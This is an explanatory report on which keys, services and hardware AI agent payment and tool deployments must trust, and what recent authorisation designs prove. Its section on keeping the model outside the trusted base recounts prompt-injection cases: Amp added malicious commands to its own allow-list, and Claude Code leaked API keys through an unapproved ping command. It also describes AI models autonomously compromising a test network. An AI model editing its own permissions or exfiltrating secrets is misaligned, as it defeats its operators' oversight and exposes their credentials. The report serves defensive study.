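# The trusted computing base of AI agent deployments: how far security depends on key management and hardware attestation

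## What a trusted computing base is and where an agent's keys fit in it

A trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, software, keys and people whose failure or compromise can break a stated security guarantee. The term comes from work on military computers in the 1970s and 1980s. It now matters for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. When an agent can move money or change software, the services it calls may require a cryptographic signature before they act. Security then depends on everything that can produce or approve a valid signature.

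A company might let an agent handle its supplier invoices. An invoice for $4,800 arrives by email, and the agent reads it and requests a payment. A policy service, an ordinary program with fixed rules, approves the request after checking that the supplier is on the company's list and that the amount is under the company's $5,000 limit for unattended payments. A key management service (KMS) then signs a payment order with the company's key. A KMS stores keys and uses them on request for callers its access policy permits. The bank verifies the signature and sends the money. The bank is the relying party, which is the service that receives a signed request and decides whether to act on it. The company wants the bank to pay only what the policy allows.

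### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different levels of clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the conclusions of a panel that the Air Force had asked for a research plan. The panel worried most about the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every attempt, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

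Because the system must invoke the monitor every time, Anderson argued that any programs that escape the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. His example was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but for input and output the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that memory check switched off. If GCOS III itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, and nobody could test it completely.

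The study also assumed that the system reliably identifies its users, that someone guards the machines, and that the communication lines are safe. For an agent that acts through signatures on rented cloud servers, meeting these assumptions is most of the problem, because keys identify the agent and someone else owns the machines.

The Department of Defense (1985) turned the idea into a standard for evaluating and buying computers, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, called the Orange Book after its cover. (The National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books* dates the first edition to August 1983.) The Orange Book defines the TCB as the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce the security policy. In the highest-rated products, most other components could be completely untrusted. If an application enforces the policy, the TCB includes that application and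 the parts of the operating system it needs. The glossary adds that correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. In the invoice example, those parameters are the supplier list, the $5,000 limit and the access policy of the KMS.

The word "trusted" in "trusted computing base" causes a lot of confusion. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a textbook, uses the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In the chapter's example, an NSA employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet is "trusted but not trustworthy". *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues at the internet standards body IETF, draws much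 the same distinction between trust, which is a choice one party makes about another, and trustworthiness, which is a quality of that other party. Because the failure of any trusted component can break the security policy, it is better to have fewer of them.

### Keys, signatures and what a bank may conclude from them

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key, and nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one. To sign a message, software reduces it to a digest, a short value of fixed length, and applies the private key to the digest. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and any change to the message makes the check fail.

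A valid signature on the payment order shows that someone able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show who signed them, whether the company owes the money, or whether the order is new. The textbook chapter notes that authenticity, in the literature on security protocols, means integrity plus freshness, so the bank should also check something like an invoice number. Otherwise anyone who captures the order can send it again, and the supplier gets $9,600.

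Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, worked out the logic of such conclusions. They separate authentication (who made this request?) from authorisation (who may do this?), and they use the word "principal" for anything that can make a request, including a person, a machine or a key. Their central relation is "speaks for", written ⇒. If *A* speaks for *B*, a receiver may treat whatever *A* says as something *B* has said:

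(*A* ⇒ *B*) implies ((*A* says *s*) implies (*B* says *s*))

Let *K* be the company's public key and *s* the statement "pay this supplier $4,800". The valid signature lets the bank conclude "*K* says *s*". The bank has also held the premise *K* ⇒ Company since the company opened the account. It follows that the company says *s*, so the bank only has to check whether the company may spend from that account.

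All of this follows mechanically from the premise that a public key speaks for the principal that knows the matching private key. Lampson and colleagues also assume, without analysing it, that the encryption, the hardware and the local operating systems are sound. With a KMS, nobody at the company knows the private key, so the premise needs restating. In practice, the key speaks for whoever can get the KMS to sign.

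The same work defines the TCB in a way that suits networks better than the Orange Book's definition. The TCB is the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. In a well-organised system, the TCB contains only the checking algorithm, the encryption mechanism and the keys. The network that carries a signed order and the disk that stores it are both outside the TCB. Components outside it should be "fail-secure", so that a fault in one may block a legitimate payment but never release a wrong one.

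Many services accept something weaker than a signature: a bearer credential, such as an API key or an access token, which is a secret string that works for anyone who presents it. The credential is sent with every request, so anyone who captures a request can reuse it, whereas a signed order reveals nothing that would help a thief sign another. Agents tend to hold several bearer credentials. A company can therefore protect its signing key with the best hardware available and still leave a credential in the agent's settings that lets a thief get orders signed with that key.

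### Protected hardware and attestation

Any program with enough privileges can read a private key that software keeps in a file or ordinary memory. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that uses private keys internally without revealing them. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip in a computer that holds keys and records which software started. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a processor-protected area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read. It can run a whole program, such as the policy service.

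Protection alone does not show an outsider what is running. *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, an essay by an engineer building a certificate-issuing service on such hardware, gives the example of a small, carefully reviewed signing service. An attacker who swaps that service for a lookalike gains the same access as before. Reducing the TCB therefore helps little unless someone can show that the reduced version is the one in use.

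Remote attestation is meant to show this. It is a signed statement, by the hardware or its operator, of which measured software is running, where a measurement is a cryptographic hash that identifies the software. Birkholz and colleagues describe three roles. Suppose the policy service runs in a TEE and the bank wants proof of that. The machine is the attester: its hardware measures the policy service and signs the measurement with an attestation key, which produces evidence. A verifier checks that signature with the help of an endorsement, typically a manufacturer's certificate for the key, and compares the measurement with reference values, the known-good hashes. The relying party, here the bank, receives the verifier's result and applies its own rules to it. (A KMS can play this part too, and refuse to use a key for software with the wrong measurement.)

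Measurements are often taken in layers. In one example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system kernel. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it. A TPM similarly depends on another component to supply measurements, since it collects none itself.

With attestation, the bank therefore relies on the chip's manufacturer, the verifier and whoever supplied the reference values, instead of relying on the company's server administrators to run the right program. Anyone who obtains the attestation key can forge the whole statement. A matching hash identifies the policy service but does not show that its rules are sound.

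### What could go wrong with a $4,800 payment

The table lists the components that could cause a wrong payment in the invoice example, with the status that designers normally give them.

| Component | How it could cause a wrong payment | Usual status |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice and the email around it | Contains false details, or instructions aimed at the model | Untrusted |
| The language model | Misreads the amount, or follows the hidden instructions | Untrusted |
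| The agent's software and tools | Alter the request on its way to the policy service | Untrusted, if they cannot reach the KMS directly |
| The agent's credential for the policy service | Lets a thief submit requests as the agent | Trusted, but easy to overlook |
| The supplier list | Holds an attacker's account number under a real supplier's name | Trusted, but easy to overlook |
| The policy service and its rules | Approves an order it should refuse | Trusted |
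| The build and update process for that service | Delivers altered code | Trusted |
| The servers under that service and their operator | Change the program or its memory | Trusted; a TEE narrows this |
| The KMS access policy and its administrators | Admit a caller that skips the policy service | Trusted |
| The KMS, its HSM and the signing key | Sign an order nobody approved, or leak the key | Trusted |
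| The bank's verification software and its copy of the public key | Accept a forged order, or an attacker's key | Trusted |

Eight of the eleven items in the table are trusted, and they belong to at least three organisations (the company, its cloud provider and the bank). Several are settings or procedures that no product specification would list. The KMS's access policy is especially important because, if it admits the agent's own credential as well as the policy service's, the agent can reach the key directly. The system then no longer invokes the check every time, and by Anderson's argument the agent and its language model become part of the security apparatus.

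### Why designers keep the language model outside

An agent has to read text from strangers, and that text can contain hidden instructions that redirect what the agent does. This is called prompt injection. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines agents from the standpoint of classic systems security and finds that many of them have a "probabilistic and opaque" TCB, because they rely on the model's own good behaviour to prevent an attacker from causing harmful actions.

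They consider this a poor foundation and think building provable defences on it is challenging and perhaps impossible. They give three reasons. First, a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for attackers to find, and attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Second, engineers can sometimes prove that a small conventional program will always enforce a policy, but nobody can prove this of a language model. Third, models work on continuous representations of their input, which lets attackers search efficiently for text that looks harmless but still causes a violation. A growing number of designs therefore treat the model as untrusted and put fixed checks around it.

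Their definition of a TCB differs a little from the Orange Book's. They describe it as a component or assumption that the attacker cannot influence, which is closer to a requirement for a good TCB than to a test of what belongs in one. By the Orange Book's test, a model that reads an attacker's email is part of the TCB if no later check would stop a bad request from it, even if the attacker can easily influence the model.

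A diagram may show the model outside the trusted computing base even when the system's security still depends on it. Christodorescu and colleagues review eleven attacks, including one on Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Amp kept a list of commands it could run without asking in a settings file that it could edit, and an injected prompt had it add malicious commands to the list. The equivalent in the invoice example is an agent allowed to "tidy up" the supplier records. Another case repeated the GCOS III mistake on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but exempted ping, a tool that tests whether a computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read API keys and send them out inside the address that ping looked up.

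A serious difficulty with fixed checks is that somebody has to write the rules. In the paper's example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on one issue in a software project and then, a moment later, to summarise it. The two tasks need different permissions, and no developer could have listed them beforehand. Some of the defences the paper surveys generate the policy from the task description, and if a language model does this, the trusted computing base includes a model again. Payments are easier than most cases because the company's rules change slowly and a payment order, unlike a series of clicks on a web page, gives the payee and the amount in plain fields that a simple program can check.

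Even there, the model stays outside the trusted base only for guarantees that the rules can express. Suppose a real supplier sends a $4,800 invoice for goods that never arrived. The supplier is on the list and the amount is under the limit, so the policy allows the payment and the bank makes it. The company may have believed it had a different guarantee, that it pays only what it owes. The model is part of the trusted base for that guarantee, because nothing after it checks whether the goods arrived.

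### Three ways a signing key fails

A wrong payment can carry a valid signature because someone copied the key, used it without permission, or used it with permission for the wrong thing. The bank sees the same signature in all three cases, but the company has quite different options for dealing with each.

Most key-protection hardware exists to prevent a key from being copied. An attacker might find the private key in a backup, buy it from an employee, or work it out by measuring the power a device draws. They can then sign orders on their own machine, where the company can neither log nor interrupt the signing. The company can stop this only by replacing the key and getting every relying party to stop accepting the old one. This takes time because, as Lampson and colleagues explain, receivers store the fact that a key speaks for someone and refresh it only when it expires. Making these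 records expire sooner shortens the delay but adds traffic.

An attacker can use a key without permission and without extracting it. For example, they could steal the policy service's credential, or take over an administrator's account and loosen the access policy, and the KMS would sign their requests. Even an HSM that works perfectly does not prevent this. The essay on owner-operated hardware describes the same limit on Apple laptops, where an attacker with full administrative control cannot extract a key from the security processor but can still make the processor use it, subject to any consent prompts. However, the attacker needs continued access, and every signature passes through a service that can log it, so the company may notice the misuse and can cut off the caller without changing the key.

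A key can be used with permission to sign the wrong order even when there is no intruder in the system. The agent was entitled to request the signature, the policy service to approve it and the KMS to produce it, but the order was wrong because of a prompt injection, a forged invoice, a misread digit or a badly written rule. Security engineers call a component a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority for them. Hardware protection and attestation don't help, because the key and the software are both genuine. Better rules, a second source of information about what the company owes, or a person who looks at the order might help.

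The last two failures can look alike in the logs. If a thief steals the agent's credential and uses it to send the policy service a request for $4,800, every later step has a permitted caller. This still counts as use without permission, because the thief had no right to make the request. In a prompt injection, the agent itself starts the request, and the attacker only supplies content that it reads.

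Restricting what a key can authorize limits the damage from all three. Lampson and colleagues mention a qualified form of "speaks for", in which a key speaks for its owner only on certain kinds of statement. For example, a bank could accept the company's key only for payments under $5,000 to supplier accounts on an agreed list. Even a thief with a copy of the key could then send money only to those suppliers. The trusted computing base would then also include the bank's copy of the list and anyone who can change it.

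## What two agent authorisation systems prove and what they assume

In 2026 several groups published designs that put signatures and fixed checks between an agent and the services it calls. Two of these are Authenticated Workflows, published in February by the company MACAW Security and the nonprofit ROOST, and CONTINUITY, published in September by the company ZAST.AI. Both come with proofs and a list of what the proofs assume, so readers can work out which failures each design would survive. Both can survive the theft of some keys, but neither can survive an attacker who controls the system that decides which keys to trust.

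### A signature and a policy check on every call

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, start from the fact that a language model processes a user's request and the text of a document in the same way. They don't try to make the model tell instructions from data. Instead, they treat an agent system as a network of components that do not trust one another. Every agent, tool, data source and model gets its own key pair, and every call from one to another carries a signature:

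Invocation = (Args, Policy, MAC), where MAC = Sign(*K*, Args ‖ Policy)

In the invoice example, Args would hold the payee and the $4,800, Policy would name the rules that apply to the payment, and *K* would be the agent's key. The symbol ‖ means that Args and Policy are joined before signing. Because the signature covers both, an attacker who intercepts the call cannot substitute laxer rules for the same payment. The signed call also includes a sequence number, and the receiver rejects any number it has already processed.

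MAC stands for message authentication code, which to cryptographers usually means a code made with a shared secret. Rajagopalan and Rao allow *K* to be either a shared secret or a private key, and they ran their speed tests with ECDSA, a common public-key signature scheme. If *K* is a shared secret, anyone who can check a call can also produce one.

A policy enforcement point checks each call on arrival. This small verifier runs as a library inside the receiving program or as a separate process next to it. It fetches the caller's public key from a central agent registry and checks the signature. It then confirms that nobody has substituted a different policy, fetches the policies that apply, and evaluates the call against them. If any check fails, the call does not run. After a successful call, the tool signs its result so that the policy for a later call can require proof of an earlier step,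 such as a signed record that goods arrived. Rajagopalan and Rao call these signed records attestations, but they differ from remote attestation.

Several policies usually apply to one call, and the enforcement point combines them by intersection. It allows only what every policy allows, denies whatever any policy denies, and applies the tightest limit. For example, the company's policy might allow payments up to $5,000 and deny foreign accounts, while the payment tool's own policy allows up to $10,000 but requires proof of delivery. Together they allow domestic payments up to $5,000 with proof of delivery. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that adding a policy can never widen what is allowed, which follows from how intersections work. However, a missing policy adds no restrictions, so anyone who can delete the company's policy from the central store can raise the limit to $10,000 and allow payments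 to foreign accounts without writing a permissive rule.

### Five attacker powers and three assumptions

The proof's seven lemmas cover authenticity, tamper evidence, non-repudiation, policy enforcement, safe composition across software frameworks, the completeness of the list of boundaries (prompts, tools, data and context), and the independence of the enforcement points. Rajagopalan and Rao give the attacker five powers, A1 to A5, and make three assumptions, L1 to L3.

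| Power or assumption | Content | Where it enters the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A1, application control | The attacker controls application code | Authenticity and policy enforcement: the code cannot sign as another component or change the policy named in a signed call |
| A2, content injection | The attacker plants text in data, prompts or context | Policy enforcement: the check is the same whatever the model has read |
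| A3, component compromise | The attacker takes over components and gets their private keys | Authenticity and independence: a stolen key signs only as its owner, and capturing one enforcement point does not weaken the rest |
| A4, network attacks | The attacker intercepts, replays or alters traffic | Authenticity and tamper evidence: altered calls fail the signature check, and replayed calls fail the sequence check |
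| A5, compositional attacks | The attacker spreads an attack over many steps or frameworks | Tamper evidence and safe composition |
| L1, cryptographic hardness | Nobody can forge a signature without the private key | Authenticity, tamper evidence and independence |
| L2, trusted control plane | The agent registry, policy store, logging and routing are sound | Only the independence lemma names it, but authenticity and policy enforcement need it too, since the keys and policies come from there |
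| L3, enforcement integrity | The enforcement points run correctly | The independence lemma names it, and every lemma in which an enforcement point rejects a call needs it |

A3 gives the attacker a lot of power. An attacker who steals the invoice agent's key can request payments as that agent, but only to listed suppliers and only under $5,000, and cannot act as any other component. A3 conflicts with the non-repudiation lemma, whose proof assumes that only a key's owner can produce its signatures. This is false once an attacker has stolen the key, and a signed log entry then shows only that someone used the agent's key.

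The treatment of A5 is less thorough. The proof shows that an attacker cannot alter the session's history or replay old calls without detection. But an attacker can send ten false invoices for $4,800 each without doing either, and the company loses $48,000 unless someone has written a rule limiting the total.

L3 is the assumption to worry about on an ordinary server. By default the enforcement point runs inside the program it guards, and A1 gives the attacker control of that program's code. Rajagopalan and Rao assume that the company's frameworks are immutable and that every operation goes through them. They put debuggers and memory corruption out of scope, and compare an attack on the framework to an attack on an operating system's kernel. They add that the remote side checks each call again, which limits what an attacker gains by disabling a local check. This second check helps if the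 payment tool runs on another machine, but there is no remote side if the tool runs in the same process as the attacker's code.

### When the registry accepts an attacker's key

The proof allows for the theft of a component's key but assumes that the registry's list of public keys is correct. Suppose an attacker generates a key pair and uses an administrator's stolen password to record the public key under the invoice agent's name. They then write a call for a $4,800 payment to a listed supplier whose bank details they have already changed, name the correct policy, and sign the call with the private key.

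The payment tool's enforcement point looks up the invoice agent's key in the registry and gets the attacker's key instead. The signature is valid, the policy is the right one and the amount is under the limit, so the payment goes through. Nobody has forged a signature, and L1 still holds. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the premise *K* ⇒ invoice agent is false, though every step after it is correct.

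The independence lemma does not help, because all the enforcement points read the same registry and one false entry affects them all. The attacker's gain depends on the name they can attach to their key. The invoice agent's name gives them that agent's permissions, and a name that belongs to the warehouse system would let them sign false proofs of delivery. The company might notice if the new key replaced the old one, since the real agent's calls would start to fail, but registering an extra agent instead would cause no failures.

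Such a registry changes constantly, which makes a false entry harder to spot. Agents create other agents and tools, and the system issues keys to these automatically so that no administrator has to approve each one. Employees sign in through the company's existing login system and receive temporary keys for the session, so anyone who can sign in as an employee gets genuine keys. The login system is therefore part of the trusted computing base, although L2 does not list it. Agent Authenticator, a design combining hardware keys, attestation and human approval, explicitly excludes compromise of the identity provider. Administrators can revoke a key immediately through the registry, which helps a lot when a component's key is stolen but much less if the attacker is also an administrator.

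Rajagopalan and Rao tested 18 variants of 11 attack patterns across frameworks and configurations, for a total of 174 test cases. The system blocked every attack without blocking any legitimate operation. Some tests imitated two real attacks in which hidden instructions had led an agent to leak credentials. One was on OpenAI's Atlas browser and the other on a GitHub server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to call tools. In the Atlas test, the instructions misled the model, but the attack failed because the file policy denied access to credential files.

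This is good evidence that the software applies its rules. It is weaker evidence about security in general, because the same people chose the attacks and the policies, and a fixed rule that blocks a file once will block it every time. None of the 11 patterns targets the registry, the policy store or the enforcement code, so the tests don't show whether L2 and L3 are safe to assume.

### CONTINUITY and what happens between two signatures

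*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) studies a failure that can occur even when the registry is correct. A policy gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", an alias for a supplier's bank account. An adapter, which translates requests into the bank's format, has to replace the alias with an account number. A compromised adapter fills in the attacker's account and signs the result with its own key. If the system issues its final permit after this step, the permit covers the attacker's account. Every signature is valid, but nothing connects the account the gateway approved to the account that receives the money.

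In CONTINUITY, every such change needs evidence from a source other than the component that made it. A task begins with a root grant, which is a signed statement of what the task may do. A separate trusted entry point signs the first message, and each stage then signs a receipt that ties its output to its input. A verifier works out which fields changed and rejects any change that the deployment's rules do not allow. To replace the alias, the adapter needs a trusted directory's signed statement that this alias belongs to this account. Values from untrusted text also need signed evidence. Before the amount on an emailed invoice can go into a payment order, a trusted validator must sign a release for that exact value in that exact field.

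If the whole chain passes, the verifier issues a single-use permit for one exact action. The component that carries out the action, called the finality sink, checks the permit again just before acting, in case someone has revoked the grant. Zheng and Yang prove that, under seven conditions, every protected action has a valid chain behind it, even if an attacker fully controls the model. One of the conditions is Anderson's old requirement that no action can bypass the check.

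They also declare their trusted computing base. It contains:

- the deployment policy, which names the parties that may start tasks, issue root grants and validate information;
- the table that assigns each stage its component and its rules;
- the digests of trusted tool descriptions, and the current policy;
- the definitions of permitted values and permitted changes, and the standard encoding of messages;
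- the verifier, the permit issuer, the revocation records, the record of used permits and the finality sinks;
- the cryptographic keys, and the mechanisms that provision, rotate and revoke them.

The last item covers all of key management. The prototype has no key rotation, no hardware protection for keys, and no rule requiring several people to approve a grant. Its trusted core is 1,523 lines of Python, which a reviewer could read in a few days, but that count excludes the Python runtime, the cryptographic library and the operating system. A flaw in any of these could undo the checks.

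What a thief can do depends on which key they steal. A thief with the key that signs root grants can write a grant that raises the payment limit from $5,000 to $500,000. The task then passes the later checks because it stays within its grant. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that their rule against gaining authority along the way "cannot repair a maliciously authorized root". The thief still needs a first message from the trusted entry point that matches the grant, because that message is signed with a different key. Otherwise, stopping the thief depends on the company noticing the theft and no longer trusting the stolen key.

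A thief with the adapter's key can do much less. They can sign any output as the adapter, but the verifier will not accept that key for a root grant, the gateway's approval or a directory entry. If they put in their own account number, the directory's signature is missing and the payment fails. This protection depends on the rules for the stage. If the rules were loose enough to let the adapter choose any account at a particular bank, the thief could do so too.

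### What 2,560 blocked attacks are evidence of

To test the prototype, Zheng and Yang defined 32 types of fault, such as a reused permit, a lost source label or a signature from a component with the wrong role. They tried each fault in four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), with 20 variations in each, making 2,560 attacks. They added 700 legitimate tasks and 200 ambiguous ones, in which a value from outside had no release. CONTINUITY allowed no harmful actions, completed all 700 legitimate tasks and escalated all 200 ambiguous ones.

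Zheng and Yang ran the same attacks against six simpler configurations. A list of allowed tools stopped none of them, and a gateway that checked policy let 96.9% through. The strongest configuration combined the gateway with a permit for the exact final action and let 65.6% through, because neither check covered what the adapter did between them. The configurations were simplified stand-ins that they wrote themselves, so the figures do not show how CONTINUITY compares with any named competitor.

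Zheng and Yang describe this as conformance testing and warn against reading the results as an attack rate. No language model took part. Each attack began with the harmful action already written, and the actions ran in an in-memory simulation. The 20 variations changed names, amounts and identifiers but kept the same underlying fault, so there were effectively 128 tests, one for each fault in each setting. The strongest simple configuration failed 84 of them, or 65.6%. That percentage would have been lower if Zheng and Yang had included more faults that a gateway catches.

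The same applies to the finding that none of the 2,560 attacks succeeded. The attacks were not independent random samples of what real attackers do, so the result can't be used to calculate an upper limit on the true success rate. If they had been, zero successes would put that rate below about 0.12% with 95% confidence.

The tests are more informative about which checks matter. When Zheng and Yang stopped authenticating root grants, 16 of the 128 attacks worked again. With an unguarded route to the final action, 24 worked, and without the rule that ties each key to its role, four did. None of the 32 faults involves a stolen root key, which the design is not meant to protect against.

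### Why a verifier cannot notice the misuse of a real key

Designers have a good reason for leaving key-management compromise out of scope, beyond convenience. When a payment order reaches the bank, the bank's verifier has the message *m*, the signature *σ* and its own stored state, such as the company's public key, the agreed supplier list and the invoice numbers already paid. Its decision is some function *V*(*m*, *σ*, state). For an honest payment, the KMS applies the company's key to *m* and produces *σ*. If a thief gets the KMS to sign the same message, the KMS performs the same calculation with the same key. Since *V* has the same inputs in both cases, it has to give the same answer. (Some schemes add randomness, so that two signatures on one message differ, but the difference contains no information about who asked.)

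The signature does not show whether the request to the KMS was honest, and longer keys or better algorithms would not change that. Zheng and Yang prove a more general result about information lost between components. If the right decision depends on a fact that an earlier component drops, a later component will sometimes be unable to distinguish two situations that need different decisions. They had in mind facts such as the source of a bank account number, but the result also applies to whether the KMS request was honest.

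The usual definition of a secure signature scheme has the same limit. Cryptographers imagine an attacker who can have any messages signed, and count the scheme as broken only if the attacker then produces a valid signature on a different message. By that definition, a thief who gets the KMS to sign a false payment order has not broken the scheme. In the Resolv theft of March 2026, attackers compromised a real key service, and the signatures were valid throughout.

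A bank can therefore do better only by using information or limits that the thief does not control. Limits cap the loss but do not separate honest orders from dishonest ones. Besides the $5,000 limit on each order, a limit on the monthly total would stop a thief from sending hundreds of small orders, though it would sometimes hold up real ones. A second signer can distinguish honest orders from dishonest ones if it has its own source of information, such as the warehouse's delivery records, and the thief cannot reach its key. It adds little protection if it approves whatever the first signer has signed.

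### Two more designs with the same exclusion

In July, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposed commit-time authorisation as a defence against out-of-date approvals. An agent can read an approval, prepare an action and carry it out after someone has withdrawn the approval. Under commit-time authorisation, the service that makes the final change must check, at that moment, for one complete and current justification of the exact change.

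The word "complete" matters because a check could otherwise combine a live approval with the current version number and allow a change that no live approval covers. In Santos-Grueiro's example, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and is still live, but the ticket has moved to version 8, and someone has revoked approval 4, which covered that version. Santos-Grueiro proved in the proof checker Lean that his rule prevents such a change, provided the services that issue approvals and version numbers are honest. In a test with coding agents, a service that checked only the resource's version applied all twelve changes whose approval had been revoked, whereas a service using his rule applied none.

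He trusts the final service, the monitor in front of it, the policy and everyone who issues the evidence. He puts compromise of any of them out of scope, explicitly including issuers that sign dishonestly. A thief with the approval service's key could sign a fresh approval for the exact payment they want. The service would accept it because it would be complete and current, and the Lean proofs would still be correct.

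An earlier design, from January, concerns MCP. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, have an HSM sign a manifest, a structured description of each tool call, after a policy check. They give an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success:

*P* ≤ 2^(−*λ*) + *ε*/*T* + 2^(−*κ*)

The first term is the chance of forging a signature, and the last is the chance of altering the log without detection. With the security parameters *λ* and *κ* at 128, each is about 3 in 10^39. The middle term is the chance of replaying an old manifest, where *T* is how long a manifest is valid and *ε* is the timing uncertainty. One second of uncertainty in a 300-second window would make this chance 0.3%.

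The bound has no term for an attacker who gets the HSM to sign something false. Jamshidi and colleagues state that it does not cover insiders, malicious verification servers, compromised auditors or the extraction of keys from the HSM. The remedies they suggest include remote attestation and threshold signing, in which several parties must each contribute to a signature. Their experiments add little assurance. The system rejected more than 98.7% of invalid manifests, a figure very different from those in the bound. Some of the signing may have used a simulated HSM, and the configuration table still has the placeholder "specify actual scheme" next to the signature algorithm.

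### What the exclusion hides in a yearly risk estimate

A proof can reasonably set key management aside, but a company that has to decide where to spend its security budget cannot. Suppose the company in the invoice example has four components that could each let through a wrong payment, with these chances of failing in a given year: the policy check 1%, the agent registry 1%, the KMS 2%, and the bank's verifier 0.5%. The figures are invented, and the failures are independent. The company gets through the year safely only if all four hold:

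0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 0.956

The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 4.4%.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of failure |
|---|---|
| As described | 4.4% |
| A perfect policy check | 3.5% |
| Two independent signers, both required, in place of one KMS | 2.5% |
| Two signers with half of each one's risk in common | 3.5% |

A perfect policy check would remove less than a quarter of the risk here, though much of the work on agent security goes into that check. Requiring two signers helps more. If each has a 2% chance of failing and an attacker needs both to fail, the chance that signing fails drops to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%.

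This depends heavily on the two signers failing independently. They might share an administrator, a cloud account, a software library or a login system. If half of each signer's 2% risk comes from such a shared cause, the chance that both fail is about 1% instead of 0.04%, and the total rises back to 3.5%. If all of the risk is shared, the second signer adds no protection.

Independence matters much less for the four components in the original arrangement. However closely their failures are linked, the total must lie between 2%, the largest of the four chances, and 4.5%, their sum. A bigger problem is that attackers respond to defences. If the policy check became perfect, some of its attackers would try the KMS instead, and 2% would no longer be the right figure.

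### The assumptions in December 2026

L2 and L3 exclude attackers who take over the servers themselves. Zheng and Yang likewise assume that attackers cannot get past all the operating system's protections around the trusted components. Such assumptions were easier to accept when a break-in of this kind took skilled people a long time.

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a test of whether AI models could break into a company network on their own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of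 its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Some of Windows' credential protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended. Help Net Security quotes an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

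The setup error matters less for agent deployments than for most companies' defences. An agent that handles invoices already runs inside the company's network, and it has credentials, which the models in the test lacked. A sufficiently capable agent redirected by a prompt injection might start from a better position than those models did. With administrative control of the right servers, it could change the registry, the policy store or the enforcement points without attacking the cryptography. The test did not require the models to extract a key from an HSM or read the memory of a TEE, so it provides little evidence of how well HSMs or TEEs would resist attack. But it makes it hard to justify treating an ordinary server as safe simply because attacks on it are out of scope.

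L1 had looked like the safest of the three assumptions. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though the agencies did not consider this an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

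Rajagopalan and Rao used ECDSA in their speed tests, and CONTINUITY uses Ed25519. Neither is a post-quantum scheme, so the companies' reassurance does not cover them, but this is not evidence that either is broken. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no sign that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly.

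Newer algorithms may also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, although no production system was affected. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* mentions that on 30 November Anthropic also disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Experts thought it fell far short of breaking either. It seems wise to make the signature algorithm in these systems easy to replace.

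Replacing the algorithm in an enforcement point might take a software update and new keys, but replacing it in hardware is harder. MeriTalk reports that the NSA told operators of national security systems to prioritise firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A company that relies on a security chip with an old algorithm built in may have to replace the chip.

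## The Resolv theft of March 2026, carried out with valid signatures

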